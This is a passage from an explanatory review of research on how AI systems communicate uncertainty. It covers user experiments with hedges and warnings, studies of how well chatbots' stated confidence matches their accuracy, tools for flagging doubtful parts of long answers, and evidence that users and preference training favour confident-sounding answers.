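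However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Over the whole experiment, participants working with GPT-3.5 got 51% right, while the model got 52%. When people overruled either of the two models used for these questions, their own answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, as participants in the medical experiment could.

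*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges as people worked with an AI over several turns. In one condition, the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%, so the gap between the two doubled from 20 to 40 points.

In another condition, the hedges followed the model's uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the wrong turns with hedges and by 18 points on right turns, and neither change was significant. People told right turns from wrong ones about as well as they had without hedges. With so few turns, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the contrast suggests that people respond well to accurate warnings and that producing them is the harder problem.

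### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask the model how confident it is. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models to state their confidence while answering questions from a folder of invented financial documents. The table shows the results for two of the models when the folder also contained irrelevant files.

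| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with stated confidence of 90% or more | 118 | 81 |
| Share of these that were right | 81% | 89% |
| Answers with lower stated confidence | 5 | 37 |
| Share of these that were right | 20% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence in the first group was 98%, which was 17 points above its accuracy. Fable 5's was 94%, about 5 points above its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol also expressed nearly the same confidence every time, which matters more to a user. If an interface put a warning on every answer below 90% confidence, it would mark 61% of Fable 5's wrong answers and 24% of its right ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would mark only 15% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. If the warning had the 40-point effect from the pharmacist's example, discrimination would rise by about 15 points for Fable 5 and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

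These figures come from 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of how they were written, such as a date in a different format, so the measured overconfidence is probably too high. Both companies have since released newer models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a person who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875.

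Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did better. Brier scores also improve when a model is right more often, so they don't isolate how well its confidence tracks its errors.

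Models can be extremely overconfident on questions that are too hard for them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16% to 29% right on a difficult multiple-choice test. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they had assigned to their answers, so some of the uncertainty in those probabilities was lost when the models stated their confidence.

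Strong models can also misjudge hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Selecting problems by the model's estimates would exaggerate its overconfidence, because the list would include many problems whose chances of being solved it had overestimated.

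Even so, the estimates were useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the model would solve it. A chatbot's "90% confident" may likewise deserve more trust than its "60% confident" even if neither number is accurate.

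### Warnings beside citations and in long answers

Hedging may counteract the reassurance that citations give. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested quiz answers with and without "I'm not sure...", each with a citation that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. Hedging lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it supported the answer.

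The experiment had only six participants and no reported significance tests. Each combination contained 60 answers, so with hedging, participants accepted six fewer answers when citations didn't match and four fewer when they did. The claim that hedges work mainly against bad citations therefore depends on a difference of two answers. The larger increase in checking is more promising.

Oddly, the results also imply that people accepted nearly all the unchecked answers with mismatched citations, but only about 62% of the unchecked answers with matching ones. Half of the answers were wrong, but the paper doesn't report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so it can't show whether hedging helped people tell them apart.

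In a long answer, a single hedge at the top doesn't show which sentence is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where to mark uncertainty, found that marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. Marking doubtful relations between parts of an answer reduced web searches and clicks on links, apparently because people relied on the marks instead.

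Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed U-Lens, a tool that helps people decide what to check in a long answer. It marks doubtful words, sentences and relations, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. In the experiment, 18 people prepared AI-written background material for a teammate and could check only five items per text. They used U-Lens for one text and, for another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

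| | Support labels | U-Lens | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without errors (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 | Yes |
| Items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |

The labels and most of U-Lens's marks were based on the same statistical estimate of whether the text was accurate, so much of the improvement probably came from the ranking and explanations. Almost every item that people checked with U-Lens contained a real error, yet they misjudged more than a quarter of the items, so they must have failed to confirm many errors that the tool had led them to.

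The study didn't report how many errors remained in the finished texts. Several participants said they paid less attention to unmarked passages, and one said that if U-Lens missed an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Five checks were too few to cover a whole text with either display, but someone with more time could miss errors by checking only the marked passages.

### Do users want to see the uncertainty?

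Users and companies may both prefer answers that sound confident. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two AI answers. Voters tended to favour answers with more confident statements (a strength of 0.10, where zero means no preference) and slightly disfavoured answers that admitted limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). The preference for confidence was nearly as strong as the preference for factual correctness (0.11). These are associations, and the less certain answers may have been worse in other ways.

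Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges have a more direct commercial drawback. They lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, even though people who saw them gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Companies also train models on which answers people prefer, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be one reason explanations sound more certain than the models' probabilities justify.

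Yona and colleagues reply that warnings need not be intrusive, since a model can flag one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. They also point out that the main alternative, declining to answer when unsure, withholds many correct answers. In their simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%. If the model hedges instead, users still get those answers and can decide whether to check them.

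Lower average trust can also be an improvement. In the pharmacist's example, well-placed warnings reduce her acceptance rate from 88% to 79%, but nearly two thirds of the summaries she stops accepting are wrong. She also has good reason to trust the unmarked summaries more than before, because 94% of them are right, compared with 80% of all the summaries. But she can learn this only by finding out afterwards which summaries were right, and until she does, a competing tool that never expresses doubt may look better.
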